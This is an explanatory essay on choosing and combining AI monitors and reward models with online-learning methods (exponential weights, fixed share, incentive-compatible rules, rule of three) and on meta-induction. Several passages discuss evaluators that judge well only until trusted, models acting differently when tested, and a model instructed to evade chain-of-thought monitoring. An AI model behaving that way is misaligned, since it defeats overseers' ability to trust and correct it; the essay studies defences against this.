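It is sometimes better to hold the cases fixed when measuring accuracy, because a forecast can influence what it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if the forecast is high. If the AI forecast 10%, 60% or 90%, that would become the actual probability of a run. A forecaster that gets credit for its final accuracy may therefore gain by steering readers towards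 an outcome that is easy to predict. The paper shows that rewarding low regret, measured with the outcomes held fixed, encourages accurate forecasts without rewarding the forecaster for its choice of outcome.

Policy regret would create a similar problem for reward models if the loss were the number of wrong verdicts. The selected reward model could be one that trains the language model to write simple answers that are easy to judge. The loss therefore has to measure how good the trained language model is.

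### Selecting by the trained model's performance

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) selects reward functions this way, but for simulated robots rather than language models. A robot's real task score can be hard to learn from. If a robot hand earns a point only when it turns an object to the right position, it may never earn one by chance. Engineers therefore write a shaping reward, which also gives credit for partial progress, but a badly designed one can teach the robot to collect that credit without completing the task.

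ORSO starts with a set of candidate shaping rewards, which GPT-4 writes as computer code, and a separate control program, or policy, for each. It then repeats four steps:

1. A selection rule picks one candidate.
2. The candidate's own policy trains on it for about a hundredth of an ordinary training run.
3. ORSO measures that policy's real task score.
4. The selection rule updates the candidate's record.

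Each candidate trains its own policy, so a bad candidate cannot damage the others. Each candidate's record shows what training with that candidate alone has achieved so far, which is the comparison policy regret requires. LASeR, by contrast, trained one language model with all its reward models in turn and judged them by the training loss.

The main selection rule, D3RB, tries to keep the candidates' accumulated shortfalls in balance, where the shortfall is the gap between a policy's task score and the best achievable one. A candidate that falls behind gets fewer rounds. With N candidates, T rounds in all and k rounds for the best candidate, the theorem limits the accumulated shortfall of each candidate, with probability 1 − δ, to

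6d × sqrt(k + 1) + 5c × sqrt((k + 1) × ln(N ln T/δ)).

Here c is a constant, and d is chosen so that the best candidate's shortfall is at most d × sqrt(k). The first term is about six times that limit, and the second allows for noise in the measured scores.

The theorem assumes that one candidate's total score is at least as high as every other's at all times, and that its average score never falls. The first assumption rules out the case Zhang and colleagues use to motivate the method, in which one candidate looks best early on but levels off while another overtakes it. The second can fail under over-optimisation, because a long decline in the task score would pull the average down. The guarantee therefore does not cover some cases where a developer would most need it.

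The experiments are more encouraging. They covered six simulated tasks, with 4, 8 or 16 candidates and training budgets equal to 5, 10 or 15 ordinary runs. At the largest budget, ORSO's task score was 56% higher than that of the usual approach, which trains a policy on each candidate to completion. With a budget of at least ten runs, it also beat shaping rewards written by human experts. D3RB did best on average, and Exp3 came a close second. With 48 and 96 candidates, Exp3 spent too long exploring, while D3RB still found a good candidate.

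Five to 15 runs is a modest number for a simulated robot but would be a major expense for a large language model. A developer could compare the reward models on a smaller language model, but Razin and colleagues' results suggest that the best one there might not be the best for the larger model.

ORSO also needs a task score that the developer trusts. Speed is easy to measure in a simulator, but it is harder to measure whether a four-legged robot walks with a "nice" gait, an example Zhang and colleagues give. They suggest learning the task score from human preferences, but the learned score would be another reward model with its own errors. Those errors would probably do less harm than they would in training, because the score would only pick among a limited number of trained policies, much as in best-of-n. For a language model, people could compare the candidates' answers at intervals during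 training, but each comparison would need new labels because the answers change.

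## What if an evaluator changes, or one mistake does great harm?

An evaluator's track record can become outdated because the evaluator starts to receive new kinds of cases, because the developer uses it to monitor a new model, or because it judged well only until the developer began to trust it. Training a language model on the chosen reward model's scores also makes the record outdated, because training changes the answers that the reward model scores.

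New kinds of cases can change an evaluator's error rate even if the evaluator stays the same. Suppose a monitor errs on 2% of transcripts in which an agent edits code and on 20% of those in which the agent handles payments. If the agent used to only edit code and now handles payments in 30% of transcripts, the monitor's overall error rate rises from 2% to 7.4%. The old record still holds for code, so the developer only needs to label a sample of payment transcripts.

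A new model can change the evidence in every transcript, even if its tasks stay the same. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. A monitor's record on Sol may therefore overstate the share of violations it would catch in Astra, though OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

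Counting flags doesn't show whether the model's behaviour or the monitor's catch rate has changed. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of correct flags equals the number of violations times the catch rate, so it halves if the model commits half as many violations or if the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but to measure the catch rate, a developer needs transcripts from the new model that contain known violations.

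Retesting doesn't help if the evaluator judges well only until the developer trusts it. Someone may have trained it to fail after a certain date, or it may behave differently in tests and in real use. Its test record is then accurate, and more tests will only confirm it. So the developer has to check some of its verdicts in real use, without revealing which ones.

### A monitor that turns

Suppose monitor K is right on the first 5,000 of 10,000 transcripts and wrong on the rest, while monitor M is wrong on 5% throughout. The developer chooses between them at random using exponential weights, with a learning rate of 0.0235, which gives the best worst-case guarantee for two monitors and 10,000 transcripts.

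After 5,000 transcripts, K has no errors and M has 250. K's weight is about 356 times M's (exp(0.0235 × 250)), so K holds 99.7% of the total. From then on, K makes one error per transcript and M makes 0.05 on average, so the gap of 250 errors shrinks by an average of 0.95 per transcript. K keeps most of the weight for about 263 more transcripts.

| Transcripts | Errors of K | Errors of M | Expected errors of exponential weights |
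|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | 0 | 250 | 30 |
| 5,001 to 5,263 | 263 | 13 | 234 |
| 5,264 to 10,000 | 4,737 | 237 | 266 |
| Total | 5,000 | 500 | 530 |

The rule is wrong on 89% of the 263 transcripts in the middle row, but its final regret is 30, well within the bound of 59. Before K changed, the rule made 220 fewer errors than M, which offsets almost all the damage afterwards. Follow the leader would have been wrong on all 263 and still finished with a regret of at most about one.

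A faster learning rate wouldn't shorten the bad period, because the two weights are equal only when the two totals are equal, whatever the rate. A person looking at the record would notice much sooner. A monitor that makes no errors in 5,000 transcripts and then ten in a row has obviously changed, but exponential weights uses only the totals. An alarm for a sudden rise in recent errors could catch such a change sooner and would be easy to add, although it would react slowly if K failed only on rare dangerous transcripts.

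Neither the totals nor an alarm could have warned the developer before transcript 5,001, because until then K's record was identical to that of a monitor that would stay perfect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty for induction in general.

### Tracking the best sequence of evaluators

The best single evaluator is a poor benchmark when every evaluator fails part of the time. Ortner notes that regret can then become practically meaningless. For example, suppose one monitor is right on the first 5,000 transcripts and wrong on the next 5,000, and another does the reverse. Each makes 5,000 errors, so the regret bound allows the selector up to 5,059. Switching monitors once, at the right moment, would have avoided every error.

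*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) compares a rule with the best sequence of evaluators instead of the best single evaluator. The sequence may switch evaluators S times, and the rule's switching regret is its total loss minus that of the best such sequence. The paper's fixed-share algorithm adds one step to exponential weights. After each update, the developer rescales the weights to sum to 1, takes a small fraction α of every weight and divides the total equally among all N evaluators.

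This step changes an evaluator's weight from v to (1 − α)v + α/N, where N is the number of evaluators. With ten monitors and α = 0.001, no monitor's weight can fall below 0.0001. A monitor with a terrible record can therefore recover quickly once it starts to do better than the others.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a bound for any choice of η and α. With the best choice for S switches, it gives

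switching regret ≤ sqrt((n/2) × ((S + 1) ln N + S ln(en/S))),

where e is about 2.718. The first term inside the brackets is the price of not knowing which S + 1 evaluators to use, and the second is the price of not knowing when to switch.

In principle, a developer could treat every possible sequence of evaluators as a separate evaluator and run ordinary exponential weights over all of them. With ten monitors, 10,000 transcripts and five switches, there are about 5 × 10²³ sequences, and the regret bound is 522. Fixed share has a bound of 533, which is almost the same, and needs only ten weights.

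In the example of K and M, the best sequence uses K until it turns and M afterwards, and makes 250 errors. With one switch, fixed share makes at most 241 more than that on average, or 491 in total, whereas the guarantee for exponential weights is 559. With the best settings for one switch (η of about 0.096 and α of about 0.0001), the expected total for fixed share is only about 310 errors, compared with 530 for exponential weights. This is because M still has about 1% of the weight when K turns, so K loses its majority after about 50 transcripts instead of 263.

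Allowing for switches between monitors weakens the guarantee when nothing changes. For ten monitors and 10,000 transcripts, the bound on extra errors, compared with the best sequence of monitors, rises from 107 with no switch to 272 with one and 723 with ten. Allowing for one switch therefore improves the guarantee only if the best sequence makes at least 165 fewer errors than the best single monitor.

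The developer also has to guess S in advance to choose η and α. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes AdaNormalHedge, a method by Luo and Schapire with no such parameters. For bandit feedback, where the developer learns only the chosen monitor's loss, Ortner describes a variant of Exp3 with a switching regret of order sqrt(SNn ln(Nn)). For ten monitors and one switch, that is about 1,070 errors, ignoring constant factors.

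Fixed share can also limit regret over every short stretch of transcripts. In the 263 transcripts after K turns, exponential weights makes 221 more errors than M. If the developer sets η and α for stretches of that length, fixed share makes at most 31 more errors than the better monitor in any such stretch, according to the bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. But 10,000 transcripts contain 38 of these stretches, so the bound allows nearly 1,200 extra errors in total. Reacting this quickly is therefore worthwhile only if changes are frequent or a bad stretch is especially harmful.

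### Evaluators with an interest in being chosen

Weighting evaluators by their past losses can also create an incentive to misreport. A company that sells monitors earns more if developers choose its product, and it can tune the monitor's answers to make that more likely. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies this problem with human forecasters in mind. Election pollsters have a similar incentive when a website publishes their accuracy ratings, because a low rating can lose them business.

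Their experts hold a private belief about each case but may report any probability, and they report whatever gives them the highest expected weight. Whether honesty pays depends on the loss function. Suppose a monitor's developer believes that the chance of misconduct is b and has the monitor report p. Under squared error, the expected loss is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b),

which is lowest at p = b. A loss function with this property is called proper.

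Under absolute error, a monitor that believes the probability of a problem is b but reports p has an expected loss of b + (1 − 2b)p. If b is below 50%, this loss is lowest at p = 0. A monitor whose estimate is 40% therefore does best to report 0%, and ten such monitors would all report 0%. The lost information matters most when misses do great harm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a transcript is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1%.

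If each round multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − η × loss, the expert's expected weight is highest when its expected loss is lowest, so under squared error it does best by reporting honestly. For absolute error, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no natural rule for selecting experts can bring average regret to zero when regret is measured against the experts' true beliefs. Their best rule that encourages honesty under absolute error has a long-run loss of up to 2.62 times that of the best expert. In their simulations, rules that encourage honesty had much lower regret than standard rules.

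Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, point out that experts probably care about their share of the total weight, because it determines how often the rule selects them. Even squared error can then reward a false report. Suppose three experts have equal weights, two report a 0% chance of an event, and the third believes the chance is 50%. If the event happens, the other two lose weight and the third expert's share grows. The third expert can therefore raise its expected share by reporting slightly more than 50%, which improves its score if the event happens and worsens it otherwise.

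The gain from lying is tiny in this example. Even with a learning rate of 0.5, the best report, about 53%, raises the third expert's chance of selection from 38.55% to 38.57%.

Freeman and colleagues remove the incentive entirely with the Weighted-Score Update. It multiplies an expert's probability of selection by

1 − η × (the expert's loss − the weighted average loss).

The probabilities still sum to 1 without rescaling, and each is a linear function of the expert's own loss. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains why this works in general. If the update is linear in a proper loss, maximising the next probability is the same as minimising the expected loss. The update's regret is at most 2 × sqrt(n ln N), or about 303 errors for ten monitors (N) and 10,000 transcripts (n). On data from a forecasting contest, its regret was almost identical to that of a standard rule that experts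 can manipulate.

This guarantee covers only experts who care solely about the next selection. An expert who looks further ahead might accept a lower chance of being selected now for a higher chance later. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) solves this problem with lotteries. For every past case, its rule picks one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. It redraws all these lotteries each round and selects the expert with the fewest points. An honest report minimises the expert's chance of a point, and an extra point can never help, so an expert gains nothing by lying, however far ahead it looks.

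The rule's regret is of order sqrt(nN), up to a logarithmic factor. Regret now grows with the square root of the number of experts, so large pools increase it much more than when that number appeared only inside a logarithm. The proof also assumes that each expert believes the cases are independent of one another.

A more serious limitation is that all these models assume experts want only to be selected and gain nothing from a particular verdict. An incentive-compatible rule makes accurate reporting the best way to gain weight, so an evaluator whose maker planned to misuse that weight later would also report accurately at first. K's behaviour over the first 5,000 transcripts would fit such a plan. These rules are therefore a good defence against exaggerated or overconfident reports, but not against an evaluator built to report accurately until it has enough weight to misuse.

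### When one miss is worth 1,000 false alarms

Regret bounds are proportional to the largest possible loss. If a miss is a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm is a loss of 1, the bound for ten monitors and 10,000 transcripts is 107,000, which allows about 107 more misses than the best monitor makes.

Having an excellent monitor in the pool may not prevent the first miss, because the rule uses misses to identify which monitor is excellent. If only one of ten monitors flags the first dangerous transcript, picking a monitor at random with equal weights gives a 90% chance of missing it.

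*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that the usual goal of low average regret implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. If each miss has a 1% chance of causing irreparable harm, a developer with 107 misses has about a 34% chance of avoiding it, even though the average regret is one error per 100 transcripts.

One approach replaces the sum of losses with a product of payoffs. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The learner may ask a mentor what to do. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds minus its own, and the goal is for this total regret, not the average per round, to approach zero.

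Their first result is that, in the worst case, a learner that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. Their second result is that the learner can nearly match the mentor while asking for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, provided the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Both results assume that advice about one case is nearly as good for a similar case. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) turns this into a simple policy in which the learner acts alone when the situation is close to one the mentor has already handled and asks for help otherwise.

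For monitors, the assumption about similar cases is doubtful. Two commands that delete a folder can differ by only a few characters, yet one may remove temporary files and the other the only copy of a customer's data. The method would need to measure similarity by consequences rather than wording. And because the guarantee is relative to the mentor, it gives little protection if the mentor also overlooks the danger.

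### What a clean record shows

If a monitor has caught all n dangerous transcripts it has seen, its miss rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A monitor with miss rate r has a (1 − r)^n chance of catching all n, assuming the cases are independent, and that chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n.

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can conclude only that fewer than 15% of pages have one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for shorter records.

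If a monitor misses nothing harmful in 10,000 ordinary transcripts, the 95% confidence upper limit on its rate of harmful misses is 3 per 10,000. At that rate, a million more transcripts could include about 300 harmful misses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million transcripts without a harmful miss.

The limit is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts fall into 20 kinds of 500 each. The limit for each kind is 0.6%, so the average limit is also 0.6%, which is 20 times the 0.03% limit for all the transcripts together.

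Even under i.i.d. conditions, the rule of three limits only the rate of misses, so it can't exclude a first catastrophe. A rate of 3 in 10,000 is far too high if one miss could destroy a company. The developer must also know that no miss occurred, which takes more than reviewing the transcripts that the monitor flagged. Once the agent or the monitor changes, the i.i.d. assumption fails and the limit no longer applies. A regret bound still holds after such changes, but it limits a total over many cases, and the first catastrophe may be one of the misses it allows. Neither result therefore justifies relying on a monitor to prevent something that must never happen.

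Near-misses can provide more information than a count of zero harmful answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if no sampled answer was harmful. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts, using a model in which the negative logarithm of the highest such probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

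For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so making the group ten times smaller multiplies the value by two thirds. If this pattern continues, the next two values are 6.1 and 4.1. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

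Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of the riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. They tested models that answer prompts, not monitors, but a developer could try the method on a monitor that gives probabilities, using its lowest scores on dangerous transcripts. The method assumes that prompts in real use come from the same source as the test prompts.

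### Cautious ways to combine verdicts

When a missed danger could do great harm, a developer can stop trying to identify the best monitor and raise an alarm if any trusted monitor does. In the earlier example of rare dangers, ten of 10,000 transcripts are dangerous. Monitor E catches eight of them and raises 300 false alarms, while monitor F catches six and raises 100. Together they would catch eight to ten and raise 300 to 400 false alarms, depending on how much their alarms overlap.

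The next table is calculated as if those rates were exact and the two monitors' errors were independent. A miss counts as a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. In the last two rows, a person decides whenever the monitors disagree and always clears harmless transcripts. The careful reviewer stops every dangerous transcript they review, while the careless reviewer stops 14% of them, the rate at which paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command in Anthropic's comparison.

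| Procedure | Expected misses | False alarms | Reviews | Total loss, without review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E alone | 2.0 | 300 | 0 | 2,300 |
| F alone | 4.0 | 100 | 0 | 4,100 |
| Alarm if either flags | 0.8 | 397 | 0 | 1,197 |
| Careful reviewer decides disagreements | 0.8 | 3 | 398 | 803 |
| Careless reviewer decides disagreements | 4.6 | 3 | 398 | 4,603 |

The alarm rule almost halves the loss of E alone, but this assumes that E and F err independently. If E catches everything that F does, adding F prevents no misses and can cause up to 100 more false alarms. Language models often fail on the same cases, as Kohli's nine models did, and no way of combining verdicts helps on a case that every monitor gets wrong.

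The alarm rule also protects against a monitor that starts making bad judgments. If K started to approve everything, M's alarms would still count. If K flagged every harmless transcript, the agent would stop and the developer would notice at once. However, one bad monitor can make the system unusable, and false alarms add up. Ten monitors that each flag 1% of harmless transcripts would together flag up to 10%. The developer should therefore check each monitor's false alarm rate before adding it to the trusted group.

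Deferring to a person removes nearly all the false alarms and takes about 66 hours if each review takes ten minutes. It can't reduce the 0.8 misses, because both monitors approve those transcripts and no one reviews them. A careless reviewer would make the procedure worse than either monitor alone by overruling correct alarms. A trained reviewer with few cases would probably do much better than Anthropic's testers, and a developer can check this by measuring the reviewer's miss rate on known cases.

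Random audits are the best defence against an evaluator that behaves differently when tested. If the developer chooses which transcripts to audit only after the monitor has given its verdicts, the monitor cannot treat audited cases differently. Planted test cases lack this advantage unless they closely resemble real ones.

If K starts to err on every transcript, a developer who audits 5% of them at random has a 95% chance of finding an error within 59 transcripts. If K errs only on dangerous transcripts, and these are 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 60,000 transcripts to have the same chance. Audits therefore help to stop a series of failures, but they usually come too late to prevent the first one.

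Limiting what a single verdict can authorise reduces the harm a miss can do, but not its probability. The developer might have the agent work on a copy of the data, delay irreversible actions until someone can cancel them, or require a second approval above a certain value. The limits should apply to an agent's actions in total as well as to each one. They slow the work and interrupt it more often. OpenAI follows a similar principle with Astra. It describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection and also isolates its models more strictly during internal development.

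Limits on what an approved action may do can also change which evaluator is best. If backups cut the loss from a miss from 1,000 to 10, the regret allowed for ten monitors falls from 107,000 to 1,070. The total loss is then 320 for E, 140 for F and 405 for a rule that raises an alarm whenever either flags. F moves from worst of the three to best, and the alarm rule becomes the worst. A developer should therefore set these limits before comparing the evaluators' records.

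## Does meta-induction justify following the best record?

A developer who relies on the monitor with the best record assumes that past accuracy is a guide to future accuracy. Defending this assumption on the grounds that it has worked before is circular, as Hume saw, because that also means inferring the future from the past.

In 1957 the philosopher Wesley Salmon showed that the same circular reasoning can support counter-induction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has happened so far. Counter-induction's predictions have mostly failed. By its own rule, what has failed so far will succeed from now on, so counter-induction will succeed. In *The Impact of Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2021) compares the circular defences of induction and counter-induction. Both start from true premises and apply the rule they defend, yet their conclusions contradict each other. A developer who always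 picked the monitor with the worst record could defend that habit in the same way.

Counter-induction isn't bound to fail, either. Suppose the labels alternate between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", starting with "acceptable". A rule that predicts the more common label so far, and "unacceptable" when the two are tied, is wrong every time, so the opposite rule is always right.

### Reichenbach's reply

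In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach argued that induction will succeed if any method does, having given up trying to show that it will succeed. He compared someone who relies on induction to a fisherman who doesn't know whether there are fish in the sea. The fisherman should still take his net, because he has nothing to lose and may catch something.

Reichenbach's form of induction, the "straight rule", uses the frequency of an event so far to estimate its long-run frequency. If 30 of the first 1,000 transcripts are unacceptable, the estimate is 3%. If the frequency settles down to a limit, the straight rule must eventually come close to it. Otherwise, there is no limit for any method to find.

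This argument doesn't single out the straight rule, because infinitely many other rules also reach the limit, including one that guesses wildly for the first million transcripts. Nor can we tell from any finite record how close the straight rule has come. Prediction can also succeed when there is no limit, contrary to the argument's assumption. In Schurz's example, events come in runs that double in length: one unacceptable transcript, two acceptable, four unacceptable, eight acceptable, and so on. The share of unacceptable transcripts swings between about one third and two thirds forever. Someone who has spotted the pattern predicts every label correctly, while a rule that predicts the more common label so far is wrong about a third of the time.

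The argument would still fail with a more sophisticated form of object-induction, which predicts events from the pattern of past events. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates Hilary Putnam's proof that no computable method can match every other computable method. Given any program that assigns a probability to the next label, we can construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, a label to which the program assigns a probability of 50% or less. The program never learns to predict this sequence. But another program can predict it perfectly by running the first program and making the same choices.

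Reichenbach knew that a clairvoyant might do better than the straight rule. He answered that an inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's success and expect it to continue. That is a good answer, but he never showed that someone who acted on that expectation would do as well as the clairvoyant.

### Schurz's argument

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz fills this gap by applying induction to methods instead of events. The first step of his argument runs as follows:

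1. People can use only methods that are accessible to them, meaning that they can find out what each method predicts now and how well it has predicted so far.
2. In every possible world, a rule called attractivity-weighted meta-induction does at least as well in the long run as the best accessible method.
3. In the short run it may do worse, but by no more than an amount that is known in advance and shrinks as cases accumulate.
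4. So people are justified in using this rule on top of whatever methods they have, without assuming that the future resembles the past.

A second step uses the past success of science to justify object-induction. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, separates the two steps and doubts that the justification carries over, but the first step does not depend on the second.

The version of attractivity-weighted meta-induction with the best short-run bound is the same as exponential weights. A method's attractivity is its success rate minus that of the meta-inductive rule. Its weight after n cases is exp(η × n × attractivity), which equals exp(η × (the rule's total loss − the method's total loss)). Sterkenburg points out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that the rule's total loss is the same for every method, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1, leaving each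 weight proportional to exp(−η × the method's total loss).

In the earlier example, monitors G, H and J had total losses of 1, 2 and 1 after four transcripts, the rule's total loss was 1.55, and η was ln 2. The attractivity weights are 1.46, 0.73 and 1.46, and the exponential weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Under both weightings, G and J each hold 40% of the total weight and H holds 20%.

### Selection rules that are not optimal

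A rule is "optimal" here if, in the long run, it does no worse than any method in the pool, whatever happens. Schurz lists several natural rules that fail this test, and the table gives a case where each one fails. Loss is the absolute difference between answer and truth, averaged over a long run.

| Selection rule | Case in which it falls short | Rule's average loss | Best method's average loss |
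|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the leader | Two monitors; the current leader is always wrong and the other right | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Follow the leader, but switch only for a clear lead | Four monitors, each wrong only while the rule follows it | 1.00 | about 0.25 |
| Weights proportional to accuracy | One monitor is 90% accurate, the other 60% | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Linear regression on the monitors' answers | One monitor flags everything, the other nothing; 70% of transcripts are unacceptable, in random order | 0.42 | 0.30 |

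Philosophers call the follow-the-leader rule "imitate-the-best". It can still fail if it waits for a clear lead before switching methods. In Schurz's simulation, the cautious version switched only when another method led by 5 percentage points, but four "deceivers" still drove its success rate to zero. He compares them to a stock tip that draws in so many buyers during a bubble that the price crashes.

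Weighting monitors by their accuracy leaves the 60% monitor with 40% of the weight forever, whereas exponential weights would reduce its share to almost nothing. Linear regression also fails, but because it minimises squared error. In the table, it ends up answering 0.7 for every transcript, although always answering 1 has a lower absolute loss. This doesn't count against the trained combination of judges that Zhu and colleagues tested, because they scored it by squared error.

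A rule that fails in some possible world may still do well in the actual one. Follow the leader, for example, does well when the lead stops changing. The theorem gives a reason to prefer exponential weights only to someone who can't rule out the cases where follow the leader fails.

### From optimal to justified

Because the argument covers only accessible methods, one can object that a much better method may exist out of reach. Schurz replies that a method nobody can consult is irrelevant to the choice. That is convincing for a decision that has to be made today, but less so as a defence of a developer who could have found a better monitor with a week's work. Schurz accepts this, and says that people should always try to improve their pool of methods as well. His argument therefore justifies a way of using the pool, whatever its quality.

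Nobody disputes the theorem, but its long-run part is too weak to justify any particular verdict. Sterkenburg observes that infinitely many rules are optimal in the long run and that they can make any predictions at all over any finite initial period. A developer could toss a coin for the first 10,000 transcripts and use exponential weights afterwards. The tosses add at most 10,000 errors, whose share of all cases shrinks to zero as more cases come in. This rule is therefore still optimal in the long run, so if long-run optimality were enough to justify a verdict, it would also justify the verdicts reached by coin toss.

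The short-run bound rules out such freedom, so the argument depends on it more than its usual summary suggests. For ten methods and 1,000 rounds, Schurz's paper mistakenly gives the worst-case shortfall as 0.0023, but its own formula gives about 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. The tighter bound, for a learning rate tuned to 1,000 rounds, is 3.4 points. Schurz calls the short-run regrets negligible, which is true of the average regret per case after a million cases, but after a few hundred the worst case can be larger than the differences between the monitors.

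Exponential weights normally starts every method at the same weight. The argument doesn't require this, but Sterkenburg defends it as the choice with the strongest single guarantee. Suppose a developer gives one trusted monitor half the starting weight and divides the rest equally among the other nine. At the learning rate used earlier for 10,000 transcripts, the bound on extra errors relative to the trusted monitor falls from 107 to 70, while the bound relative to each of the others rises to 121. That seems a reasonable trade if the developer has good reason to trust that monitor, but the reason would have to come from outside the theorem.

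### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning seems to contradict this. It implies that all prediction methods do equally well on average if every possible sequence of labels is equally likely.

The proof is short for yes-or-no labels and absolute loss. If all label sequences are equally likely, the next label is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever came before. A rule that answers p has a loss of 1 − p if the label is 1 and p if it is 0, so its expected loss is 1/2. Every rule therefore has an expected loss of 5,000 over 10,000 transcripts, whether it follows the best record, the worst record or a coin flip.

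Yet exponential weights is never worse than follow the leader in the long run, and sometimes better. The two results are compatible because the sequences on which it is better have a total probability of zero under Wolpert's assumption that every sequence is equally likely. Under that assumption, the labels behave like tosses of a fair coin. A monitor that approves everything has about a 5% chance of being right on at least 8 of 10 transcripts, but only about a one in two billion chance of being right on at least 80 of 100. In the long run every monitor's error rate goes to 50% with probability 1, so no selection rule can do better by choosing among them.

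All the evidence that the real world is more regular than this comes from the past, so using it to reject the uniform distribution would be circular, as Hume argued. Schurz instead objects to treating that distribution as neutral. He contrasts it with one that gives equal weight to every long-run frequency of a label. After ten acceptable transcripts in a row, equal weight on sequences leaves the chance of another at 50%, and it would do so even after ten million. Equal weight on frequencies raises the chance to 11/12, or 92%. Indifference alone can't decide between the two distributions, because each is uniform, one over sequences and the other over frequencies, even though learning is impossible under the first and easy under the second.

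Wolpert has replied that his theorem doesn't depend on believing in the uniform distribution, since averaging equally over all possible distributions gives the same result. Schurz answers, correctly, that this brings the uniform distribution back one level up, because by symmetry an equal average over all distributions on sequences gives every sequence the same probability.

Wolpert's stronger objection is that for every distribution on which picking the monitor with the best record works well, there is another on which picking the one with the worst record works equally well. Schurz replies that the "pick the worst" rule can be added to the pool. If it does well, exponential weighting will shift towards it, and adding one more member barely raises the regret bound. This is a good reply, but it works only for rivals that someone has thought to include.

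The regret theorem holds for each sequence separately, so no way of averaging over sequences can refute it. But Wolpert's theorem does show that optimality does not guarantee an expected gain. Under absolute loss, someone who gave every sequence equal weight would expect the same loss from every rule, and so would have no reason to prefer or avoid exponential weights. To expect a benefit, a developer must give some probability to worlds in which some monitors stay better than others. This is a much weaker assumption than that the current leader will stay ahead.

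The tie between methods also depends on the loss function. When the labels are fair coin tosses, nothing can be learned from them, but under squared error a method that always answers 0.5 still does better than one that answers only 0 or 1. The first has a loss of 0.25, and the second has an expected loss of 0.5.

### Pools that keep growing

The theorem assumes a fixed, finite pool of methods. In 2010 Eckhart Arnold objected that optimality is not generally possible for infinite pools. A large finite pool already shows the difficulty. Suppose 1,024 monitors judge ten transcripts, and each gives a different sequence of ten yes-or-no verdicts. One of them must be right every time. If the labels are coin tosses, every selection rule still makes five errors on average. With an infinite pool, there can always be another method that has been perfect so far by luck.

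Schurz gives two replies. The first is that people can compare only finitely many methods at a time. The second is a theorem that the rule stays optimal for a pool that grows forever, provided the number of methods grows less than exponentially with the number of cases, n. That condition is correct, but the paper's formula for it is too weak. The formula requires only that the number of methods divided by eⁿ goes to zero. A pool of 2ⁿ methods satisfies this but can contain every possible sequence of n binary verdicts. The correct formula requires that the logarithm of the number of methods, divided by n, goes to zero.

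This growth condition is easy to meet for AI evaluators. Even with a pool of 100 million monitors, the bound would be only about 303 errors in 10,000 transcripts. The developer would run out of computing power long before the condition failed.

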